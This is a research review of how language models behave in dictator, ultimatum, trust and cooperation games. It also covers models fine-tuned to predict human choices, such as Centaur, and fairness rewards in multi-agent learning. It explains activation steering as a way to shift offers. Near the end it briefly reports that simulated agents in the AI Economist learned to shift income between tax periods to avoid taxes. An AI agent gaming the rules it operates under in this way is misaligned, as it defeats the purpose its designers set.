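Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 that anyone can download. They used a slightly unusual dictator game. Player A offers Player B part of a pot, and if B rejects the offer, A keeps everything, so A risks nothing by offering zero. Cook and colleagues collected about 120 answers from each model, with different pot sizes and three descriptions of the model's role. The table shows average offers as a share of the pot, calculated from their regression estimates:

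| Model | Advising Player A | Told to act as Player A | Addressed as a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
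| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |

People give about 28% on average in ordinary dictator games. Five of the models gave more than that in every role, and another three did so in at least one. The size of the pot made almost no difference. But Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to offer about 1%, and offered nearly half when told to act as Player A. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could have called either model selfish or fair, depending on the prompt.

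The models' explanations also suggest that some of them misread the game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept such offers, and Gemma 3's for offering almost nothing was that the other player would probably prefer something to nothing. Both reasons apply to the ultimatum game, but in the game the models were playing, Player A loses nothing if the offer is rejected. An offer that looks generous may therefore be an attempt to avoid a loss that rejection could not cause.

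### Are models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to these choices and concluded that nearly all the models' choices showed more aversion to inequality than people's typically do. Apart from Maverick, every model with an estimate had a β (the weight on being ahead) between about 1.5 and 3.7 and an α (the weight on being behind) between about 1.1 and 2.3. Human averages are below 0.5 for both. (Cook and colleagues swap the two letters and report logarithms.) Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero.

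These weights are much less certain than they look. The fitted formula includes a noise term for how often a model departs from its highest-scoring offer, and this game cannot separate the noise from the weights. Keeping more money always means being further ahead or less far behind, so the payoff and the penalties never vary independently. Phi 4, for example, has a fitted β of 1.48 and an α of 1.82. With a β of 0.99, an α of 0.66 and half the noise, the formula would give each offer exactly the same probability as it does with the fitted values.

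Most models' choices support a β above 0.5, the threshold for an even split. That is above the human average, but it reflects only how often these models split the pot evenly. It doesn't show that they would throw money away to avoid being ahead, as a β of 1.5 would imply.

### Changing the offers

Cook and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models more selfish. In one, they kept the payoffs but disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. Offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered no discount.

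Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguise works partly by keeping models from recalling the academic literature on dictator games. But it also changes what fairness requires, since few people would think a trader owes a bank half of a currency position. Cook and colleagues did not give the disguised version to people. A model that shares with a stranger and bargains with a bank may therefore be responding to context much as a person would.

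Describing a character for the model to play had less effect. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, with details such as occupation, age and education, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. Differences between characters explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for any other model. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant, it still offered 45% but justified the offer in professional language.

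A more direct method changes the numbers inside the model instead of the prompt. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network passes a long list of numbers to the next. To make a control vector, a researcher:

1. Writes pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent".
2. Runs the model on both prompts and records the numbers at each layer.
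3. Subtracts one set of numbers from the other, and combines many such pairs to find a direction that corresponds to the difference in meaning.
4. Adds a multiple of that direction to the model's numbers while it answers a new prompt. A negative multiple pushes the answer the opposite way.

Cook and colleagues made their vectors from the currency prompts and applied them to the ordinary dictator game, collecting about 100 answers at each strength. Pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to share when the push was extreme. The vectors came from a differently worded game, so the models were not just reacting to particular words in the dictator prompt. However, the vectors had only a slight effect in the currency game itself. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which most commercial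 services do not provide.

Incidental changes to a prompt can also affect how much a model gives. Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's message, and ran each of ten neutral wordings of the dictator game ten times. Short system prompts usually changed little, but a long one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave away a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people give a smaller share. It was far more generous when the prompt said "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

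### Ultimatum offers from 7% to 68%

Models differ even more in the ultimatum game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to propose divisions of amounts from $10 to $10,000 and to name the smallest share they would accept. They ran each combination of model, amount and players 50 times.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
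| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns: a selfish one (named after Spock from *Star Trek*), a human-like one with offers of about half, and an altruistic one with offers above half. The same model could show more than one. Llama 3.3's offers averaged 44%, close to the human average of about 40%, but it rarely behaved like an average person. It offered about 92% when playing for itself against another AI system for $10, and recommended about 20% when advising a human.

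Most of the explanations for the altruistic offers were about the risk of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised a human proposer to keep $1 and offer $9 to make acceptance more likely. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect this risk. But such large offers are hard to justify by that risk. Llama 3.3's own minimum acceptable offer averaged about 10%. When it played for itself against another AI system, it gave up 96% of what it could have kept if its opponent had the same minimum.

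Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's explanation may not show how it chose an offer. They suspect that training to be polite and helpful caused the models' excess generosity, but they did not compare the same models before and after that training.

The extremes may also be less common in consumer chatbots. Gu, in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and all five offered between 30% and 47%. Gu's models were mostly newer and larger than those of Araujo and Uhlig, but consumer chatbots also have their own system prompts, so better training may not be the only reason for the difference.

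### Do models respond to the threat of rejection?

A strategic player should offer at least as much in an ultimatum game as in a dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models, 150 times per model in each condition. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 offered more in the ultimatum game, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not at the highest stake. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game.

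Polachek and colleagues took their human benchmark from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in northeast India, where 916 people played ultimatum games for 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest amount equalled about 1,600 hours of local wages. People offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Of the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro did so consistently, and it offered much less than people did at every stake. Models generally offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, although earning money beforehand had made no significant difference to people's offers.

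Polachek and colleagues also added an instruction to imitate human behaviour. Offers rose for seven of the ten models, even though several had already offered more than people did. The instruction therefore made some models less humanlike, perhaps because the word "human" suggests kindness more than experimental results.

### Telling a model to be greedy or fair

Prompts can also name the preference directly. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had pairs of them bargain over $10 for up to five rounds. They ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Some players had to think step by step before choosing, while others had to state their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Theory of mind means reasoning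 about another person's mental state.

The instructions about character worked. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, and pairs of fair players always reached an agreement. But greedy proposers kept 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more that Yadav and colleagues expected. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training for cooperation had made the models' play less greedy, though they did not test models without that training.

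The evidence that reasoning about the other player makes offers more humanlike is weaker. Such reasoning brought opening offers closer to the expected values than step-by-step thinking did, but so did answering without explicit reasoning, by nearly the same amount. Most of the differences between reasoning methods also disappeared when Yadav and colleagues accounted for the games not being independent. They based their human norms on fixed ranges from earlier literature rather than collecting new choices from greedy, fair and selfless people. A proposer who followed the fair norm exactly would offer 50% every time, which is more than the average person offers and lacks the variation seen among people.

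### Trust without reciprocity

In a trust game, a language model can send about as much as people do but return a different share. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, compared the November 2023 to January 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard with 82 women from an earlier experiment. Each player had 12 points, and the experimenter tripled whatever the sender gave. In a single game, people and all three models sent about half of their points. The models returned 23% to 32% of what they had, compared with 17% for people.

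Although the averages were similar, people's choices had about twice the standard deviation of each model's choices, even though Ou and colleagues had hundreds of answers from each model. People also reacted more to their partners. When receivers in a repeated game returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points, while the models barely changed theirs or lowered them slightly.

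Ou and colleagues' test of reciprocity has a flaw because each model played both sides of five repeated games in a single response and never faced an independent partner. Telling a model to be selfish or unselfish changed the amounts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching models did.

### Punishing unfairness

*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models would give up points to punish unfairness towards someone else. An observer with 10 points saw another player divide 30 points with a third person. The observer could then give up between 0 and 9 points, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents, created by giving four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) many different character descriptions.

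People punished more often as the division became more unequal and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more than people did. They rarely punished an even split, but punished much more when the division was 16 to 14, and hardly more than that when it reached 20 to 10. Cost influenced the models less than it influenced people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more.

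A fitted α could miss the difference between an agent that reacts sharply to large gaps and one that treats a two-point gap as seriously as a ten-point one, because either pattern can produce a strong average dislike of inequality. If the second agent were enforcing rules, it would cause many wasteful disputes over trivial differences.

Wu and colleagues also had people and models rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were. Asking for these ratings increased punishment, more so in three of the four models than in people. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use emotion to guide decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model is more likely to punish right after writing down a strongly negative rating.

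### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Many of these results suggest a split between generous chat models and selfish reasoning models. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning models as free riders in public goods games. Lu and colleagues found GPT-4o far more cooperative than people and o3-mini almost completely selfish. In Polachek and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, GPT-5 mini's low offers often came with the textbook argument that a rational responder accepts any positive amount.

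These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. Phi 4 and its two reasoning versions allow a closer comparison because they are from the same family and the same size. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the ordinary model recommended giving 52% when it advised Player A, while the reasoning versions recommended 30% and 35%. When told to act as Player A, all three gave between 44% and 47%. Reasoning training may therefore reduce giving in some roles without making a model selfish in general.

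Having a model reason before it answers may matter less. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested two models with and without extended thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39% to 40% of its choices either way, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 26.5% with thinking and 28.5% without. Some reasoning models may therefore be selfish because of how their companies trained them, not because of the extra thinking time.

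Reasoning models are not always less humanlike than other models. In Wu and colleagues' punishment game, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 responded more to cost than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did, and so behaved more like people. In the ultimatum game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered more than Andersen and colleagues' participants did.

### Models from 2026

Affonso's study is the broadest test of newer models, with 25 models and 38 games. It includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts used neutral letters for the choices. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma:

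| Model | Cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 nano. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading an agent to a newer model can therefore greatly change how often it cooperates. A low rate in a company's smallest models also does not necessarily carry over to its largest, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

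Affonso compares these rates with a human average of about 37%, but that figure comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while the models played repeated games. The opponents also differed. Affonso tested the nine largest models only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, and ran each combination once. The smaller models also played each other. Since Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always returned cooperation and almost never forgave a defection, its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on which opponents Affonso chose. The responses to cooperation and defection are more informative because they depend less on that choice.

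Behavior also differs in the last round, when a selfish player should defect because the opponent can no longer retaliate. Affonso cites human cooperation rates of 10% to 20% in that round, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating completely. Average cooperation rates alone would not show these differences.

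Affonso interprets Claude's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Affonso published these results in April 2026, and they may not hold for the strongest models released since.

### Which findings hold up

The best-supported finding is that a single model's answers vary too little to represent a population. Araujo and Uhlig asked each question 100 times, then reduced this to 50 because the answers were so similar. Ou and colleagues found the same lack of variety in trust games. Changing the prompt adds variation, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of selfish people, conditional cooperators and altruists found in human experiments.

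Most of these models are also not selfish by default, but this finding is of limited use because some may just be recalling what people do in these games. Cook and colleagues found references to the research literature in several models' reasoning. Giving the choices neutral names helps only a little, because a model can still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. Affonso cites earlier research in which the language and cultural setting of a prompt changed how much models cooperated, so results from English prompts may not apply to other languages or cultural settings.

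Language models vary too much to support a general claim that they are fairer than people. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 7.5% to 68% across the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested, a wider range than Henrich and colleagues found across 15 small-scale societies. A claim about fairness needs to specify the model, its version, its role and the prompt.

A preference measured in one way may not predict behaviour measured in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to a set of questions, then used them to predict the last round of several games. Because the comparison covered only the last round, differences in how far ahead the models planned could not explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would earn for themselves.

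The choices in the games implied almost no altruism, although partners sometimes earned more than predicted from the estimated preferences. A model that pursues its own payoff can also help its partner when the same choice raises both payoffs. Testing whether a model gives weight to its partner's payoff therefore requires a game in which helping lowers the model's own payoff.

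## Training language models on people's own choices

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on choices that a theory prescribes. A more direct way to make a model choose as people do is to train it on choices that people made. The designer then needs many recorded choices but no formula for fairness. The model learns from people's selfish choices as well as their generous ones.

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made it by fine-tuning Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices.

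### What the model learns from

Each training example is a transcript of one participant's whole session. It starts with the instructions, then records what the participant saw, chose and received in each round. In one experiment, for example, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, B and C. The transcript records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got 0, and so on.

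For each choice a person made, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Training lowers the average loss. If 30% of people defect in a situation, the loss is lowest when the model gives defection a probability of 30%, so training pushes the model to match the whole distribution of choices, not just the most common one.

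Binz and colleagues computed the loss only on the participants' choices, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions. They left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a set of new ones 0.15% as large.

### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. In one, a familiar game about spaceships became a game about magic carpets. Another added a third slot machine to a game with two, and a third consisted of logic questions. The table shows the average loss, where lower is better:

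| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Extra slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama. The specialised model did so badly with three slot machines partly because Binz and colleagues had fitted it to the two-machine version of the game.

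Centaur also predicted people's choices better than standard economic formulas did. In an earlier version of *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) report that the model had a loss of 0.43 on a large set of choices between gambles, compared with 0.66 for prospect theory, a well-known account of how people weigh risks. Both losses were almost the same as these when Centaur was compared with a standard formula for impatience on choices between money now and more money later. Guessing at random between two options gives a loss of 0.69.

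However, Centaur was given each person's earlier choices, while the economic formulas used the same settings for everyone. When Binz and colleagues showed Centaur each choice separately, it predicted only as well as the economic formulas. Its advantage in these two experiments therefore came from using the person's earlier choices in the session. A one-shot dictator game has no earlier choices.

### Economic and social games

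These scores also come mostly from tasks that have little to do with fairness. Psych-101 mainly covers learning, memory and individual decisions, and Binz and colleagues list no scores for dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods games. They plan to add economic games to later versions of the dataset.

Two of their tests involved social behaviour. In one, participants had predicted another player's choices in four economic games. Given the same task, Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when it was an artificial agent, which the original participants had also found harder to predict. This shows that Centaur's guesses about others resemble people's guesses, but it doesn't show how much Centaur would share.

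The other test included repeated economic games and moral dilemmas that were not in the training data. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people's choices well in all of them, while Llama without fine-tuning and a smaller version of Centaur predicted them less consistently. They again measured the loss on each choice, which can be low even if the model would cooperate more or less often than people when it makes its own choices.

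### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested this difference. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for 50 rounds and the other pays out more often for the next 50. A model that always expects the participant to repeat the last choice will be right most of the time, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch machines.

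In this game, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but switched machines less reliably when it played on its own. In some runs, it kept choosing the first machine until the end. The comparison data came from a standard learning formula, not from people, but Namazova and colleagues found a similar problem in a second game with human data. People explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had used different measures and reported humanlike exploration in the same game, and the disagreement is unresolved.

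The same weakness would matter in a public goods game, where a model could predict each contribution well from the previous one and still fail to reproduce the gradual decline in contributions that occurs in human groups.

### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the choices and makes little use of the task instructions. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models.

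Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose J every time, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the participant's choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two. It did significantly better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

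The test with the false order is less damaging than it looks, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who often pressed other keys, and a good predictor should predict that this person will keep ignoring the order. The other results are more worrying for anyone who wants a humanlike player. The instructions for a dictator game and an ultimatum game may differ by only one sentence, and a model that gives too little weight to that sentence will make the same offer in both.

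Some objections are about what accurate predictions would prove. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour does not explain it, and that Centaur behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment because it lacks the basic limits of human cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes Centaur as completing a story about a participant, not taking part in the experiment. If so, Centaur's prediction that someone will share is not evidence that Centaur itself prefers to share.

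Later results answer part of this criticism. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger dataset with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. On tasks that were new to Centaur, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average, so it probably had not only memorised the quirks of its training experiments. But this test also measured prediction of the next choice, so it does not answer Namazova and colleagues' objection, and the paper does not discuss the experiments with missing instructions.

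### Training on social science experiments

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments in fields such as politics, psychology and economics. In a typical experiment, different groups read different texts and then answer the same question, such as how worried they are about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7. The model receives the text, the question and details about a person, such as age and income, and learns to predict that person's answer.

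Kolluri and colleagues measured how far the predicted distribution of answers was from the real one. Their best model was a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. In experiments it had not seen, its predictions were 26% closer to people's answers than those of the same model with prompting alone, and 13% closer than those of a prompted GPT-4o. The improvement reached 71% when the model had trained on other versions of the same experiment. Fine-tuning on people's responses can therefore improve predictions on new questions, but it works much better when those questions are close to the training data.

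Participants in these experiments give ratings and yes-or-no answers, and people may rate sharing highly without sharing much themselves. Be.FM, another 2025 model, has more relevant training data. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the data include the choices of 68,790 people in six economic games.

Fine-tuning may not always be necessary. GeCCo (2025) has a language model write short programs that describe how people choose. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that these programs predicted people at least as well as Centaur. An engineer can read such a program and check whether it contains a penalty for being ahead, for example, which is very hard to do with Centaur.

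### The 11–20 money request game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways of making language models choose like people in one simple game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but if the other player is likely to do that, 19 is better because it pays 39. If the other player is likely to reason the same way and ask for 19, 18 is better. The number someone picks therefore suggests how many steps ahead they have reasoned.

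The human benchmark was an earlier experiment with 108 players, who typically asked for 17. Gao and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, play the game 1,000 times each between February and April 2024. Most of the advanced models chose 19 or 20. Claude 3 Opus's stated reason for picking high numbers was fairness to the other player.

They then tried to bring the models closer to people:

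- Asking models to reason step by step, to act like a human or to answer as someone of a given age and background mostly did not help.
- Models that saw three example answers tended to copy them.
- Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the paper with the human results brought them closer to people, but a significant difference remained.
- Fine-tuning GPT-4o on all the choices and reasons in that paper produced a distribution that a statistical test could not tell apart from the human one.
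- Centaur gave varied answers, but their distribution still differed from people's.

Gao and colleagues compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o with the same 108 people whose choices it had trained on, so its success proves little. They suspected that light fine-tuning does not produce humanlike choices that generalise, but they did not test the model on new people or a new game, and they say their results cannot show how it would do there. Lu and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that light fine-tuning does not produce such choices.

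A fair test would be to fine-tune a model on the basic game and then give it an unseen variant. In one variant, asking for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People choose 19 more often in this variant, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. If the fine-tuned model shifted as people do, that would count against Gao and colleagues' pessimism. Kolluri and colleagues' results already count against the broader claim that fine-tuning cannot generalize, although they did not use strategic games.

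A humanlike result from a newer model would not be enough, because the model may have read about the experiment. Gao and colleagues asked the 2024 models to reproduce each game's instructions. The models almost never could for the 11–20 game, but they succeeded at least 75% of the time for the beauty contest, a more famous game that also tests how many steps ahead players reason.

### Matching people or being fair

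Companies usually train models to be helpful and harmless rather than to choose as people do. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes models worse at imitating people, who are not always harmless. Binz and colleagues' 2026 paper supports the general point. It compared models before and after companies trained them to follow instructions or to reason, and the trained versions nearly always predicted people less well. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality or education made almost no difference to how well it predicted them.

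The gap was largest for reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues did not measure generosity, so their results cannot confirm Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion that such training makes models too generous.

In the trust game, GPT-4o almost always shared the money as a trustee, while people did so only a third of the time. Training GPT-4o to match them would make it more humanlike but much less fair. Its behaviour would also become arbitrary. A selfish person consistently keeps the money, but a model that draws its choices from the whole population would share with some investors and keep everything from others, for no reason the investors could discover.

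Always taking the model's most likely choice would remove the randomness. But if a third of people share, keeping the money is the most likely choice, so the model would never share. It would then be less fair than the people it learned from and no longer match them.

Models trained to imitate people do not copy all human faults equally. Centaur did better than Llama on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Kolluri and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced a measure of demographic bias by 10.6%, but this was bias in the model's predictions, and an unbiased model can still predict unfair behaviour.

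The model also copies the particular people whose choices it was trained on. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 has a strong bias towards Western, educated participants from rich countries, and Henrich and colleagues' experiments showed that people in other societies can play differently. A designer could train only on the choices of people who shared, but would then be deciding what counts as fair, just as they would by picking a value for β.

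A negotiating agent could instead use a model of human choices only to predict which offers the other side will reject. Its designer could then decide what the agent should offer without copying the average proposer's offers.

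## Optimising group outcomes by fairness measure or by human vote

A designer can train agents directly on how rewards are distributed across the group, instead of giving each agent a preference and seeing how the group fares. This requires a way to tell a good distribution from a bad one. Some researchers have used a formula, and others have asked people to vote.

### Scoring a distribution

Four common measures are:

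- The sum of rewards counts every unit equally, whoever gets it.
- The worst-off agent's reward ignores what everyone else has.
- Nash welfare multiplies all the rewards together. Doubling any one agent's reward doubles the result, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little.
- The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and divides by the number of agents times the total reward. It is 0 when everyone has the same, and it approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

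Suppose three agents can receive either 4 each, or 3, 5 and 10:

| Measure | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 5, 10 | Better distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 18 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Worst-off agent | 4 | 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Nash welfare | 64 | 150 | 3, 5, 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 14/(3 × 18) = 0.26 | 4, 4, 4 |

The Gini coefficient is a poor training target by itself because it doesn't measure how much there is to share. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, therefore multiplied the total by an equality score, which for *n* agents is 1 − Gini × *n*/(*n* − 1). The unequal distribution scores 18 × 0.61 = 11, less than the 12 for equal shares. Nash welfare is also higher for larger totals and more equal shares, but it ranks the unequal distribution above the equal one.

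Multiplying the total reward by equality gives the richest agent's reward no weight. If that agent gets one more unit, the product stays the same because the greater inequality offsets the larger total. With three agents, the product equals twice the poorest agent's reward plus the middle agent's reward, so if those rewards are 3 and 5, the product is 11. The product also equals the sum of the agents' Fehr-Schmidt scores when α and β add up to 1.

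### Training agents to share

Group measures are hard for agents to learn from, because one agent's actions barely change them. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave each agent a reward of its own that depends on the group:

(*ū*/*c*) / (0.1 + |*uᵢ*/*ū* − 1|).

Here *uᵢ* is the agent's average reward per step so far, *ū* is the group's average, and *c* is the most an agent can earn in one step. If *c* is 1 and the group averages 0.2, the formula gives 0.2/0.1 = 2 for an agent whose own average is also 0.2, and 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33 for an agent averaging either 0.3 or 0.1. The formula penalises being ahead and being behind equally, and it gives every agent a higher value when the group does well.

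A single policy had trouble learning this, so Jiang and Lu gave each agent a controller that picks one of four sub-policies every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy learns to collect as much reward as possible, and the other three learn to behave in distinct ways. After training, the controller usually picked the reward-collecting sub-policy when the agent was below average and one of the other three when it was above average, which let other agents catch up.

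In the simplest test, four agents share one resource that only one of them can use at a time. Perfect sharing would give each agent an average reward of 0.25 per step. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the agents' rewards divided by their mean, so a lower value means more equal rewards.

| What the agents learned from | Time the resource was in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent |
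|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 |
| The group's average reward | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| The worst-off agent's reward | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Jiang and Lu's reward, single policy | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Jiang and Lu's reward, with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 |

When agents learned from the worst-off agent's reward, that agent received less than half of what it received under Jiang and Lu's method. Adding the controller raised the worst-off agent's figure only from 0.07 to 0.09, so the reward formula also mattered. The comparison with inequity aversion is weaker, because Jiang and Lu used weights that Hughes and colleagues had chosen for other games.

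Sharing doesn't always reduce the total. In a second game, ten agents hunted ghosts and grew larger and faster with each one they ate. Selfish agents ate 791 ghosts in total, but the poorest ate 1 and the richest ate 202. Agents trained with Jiang and Lu's method ate 830 in total, between 79 and 94 each. In a third game, five agents each made a different part of a product. The fair agents finished 48 products, and the selfish ones finished 19. Equality is useful in that game by design, because spare parts are worthless.

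Jiang and Lu designed a reward and proved that if every agent maximises it over unlimited time, the group uses all its resources and divides them equally. The reward formula does not depend on who did the work, which people playing public goods games clearly care about.

### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues left the agents selfish and trained a planner to tax them. In their simulated economy, four agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. The least skilled agent earned 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled 22.2. Without taxes, the less skilled agents learned to gather materials and sell them to the better builders, and incomes became very unequal.

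The planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, ten times per game, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents. The planner's reward was the change in the product of total wealth and equality, while each agent's reward rose with its coins and fell with its labour. The planner and the agents learned at the same time, because a planner trained on agents with fixed behaviour could not learn that high taxes can discourage work.

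In simulation, the planner scored 16% higher on its objective than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that sets tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. It did well even though the agents learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less.

Zheng and colleagues then had people play for money on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The learned taxes did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, so the 16% gain on the planner's objective did not carry over to human players. The learned taxes did better than the formula on a measure that gives more weight to people with low incomes.

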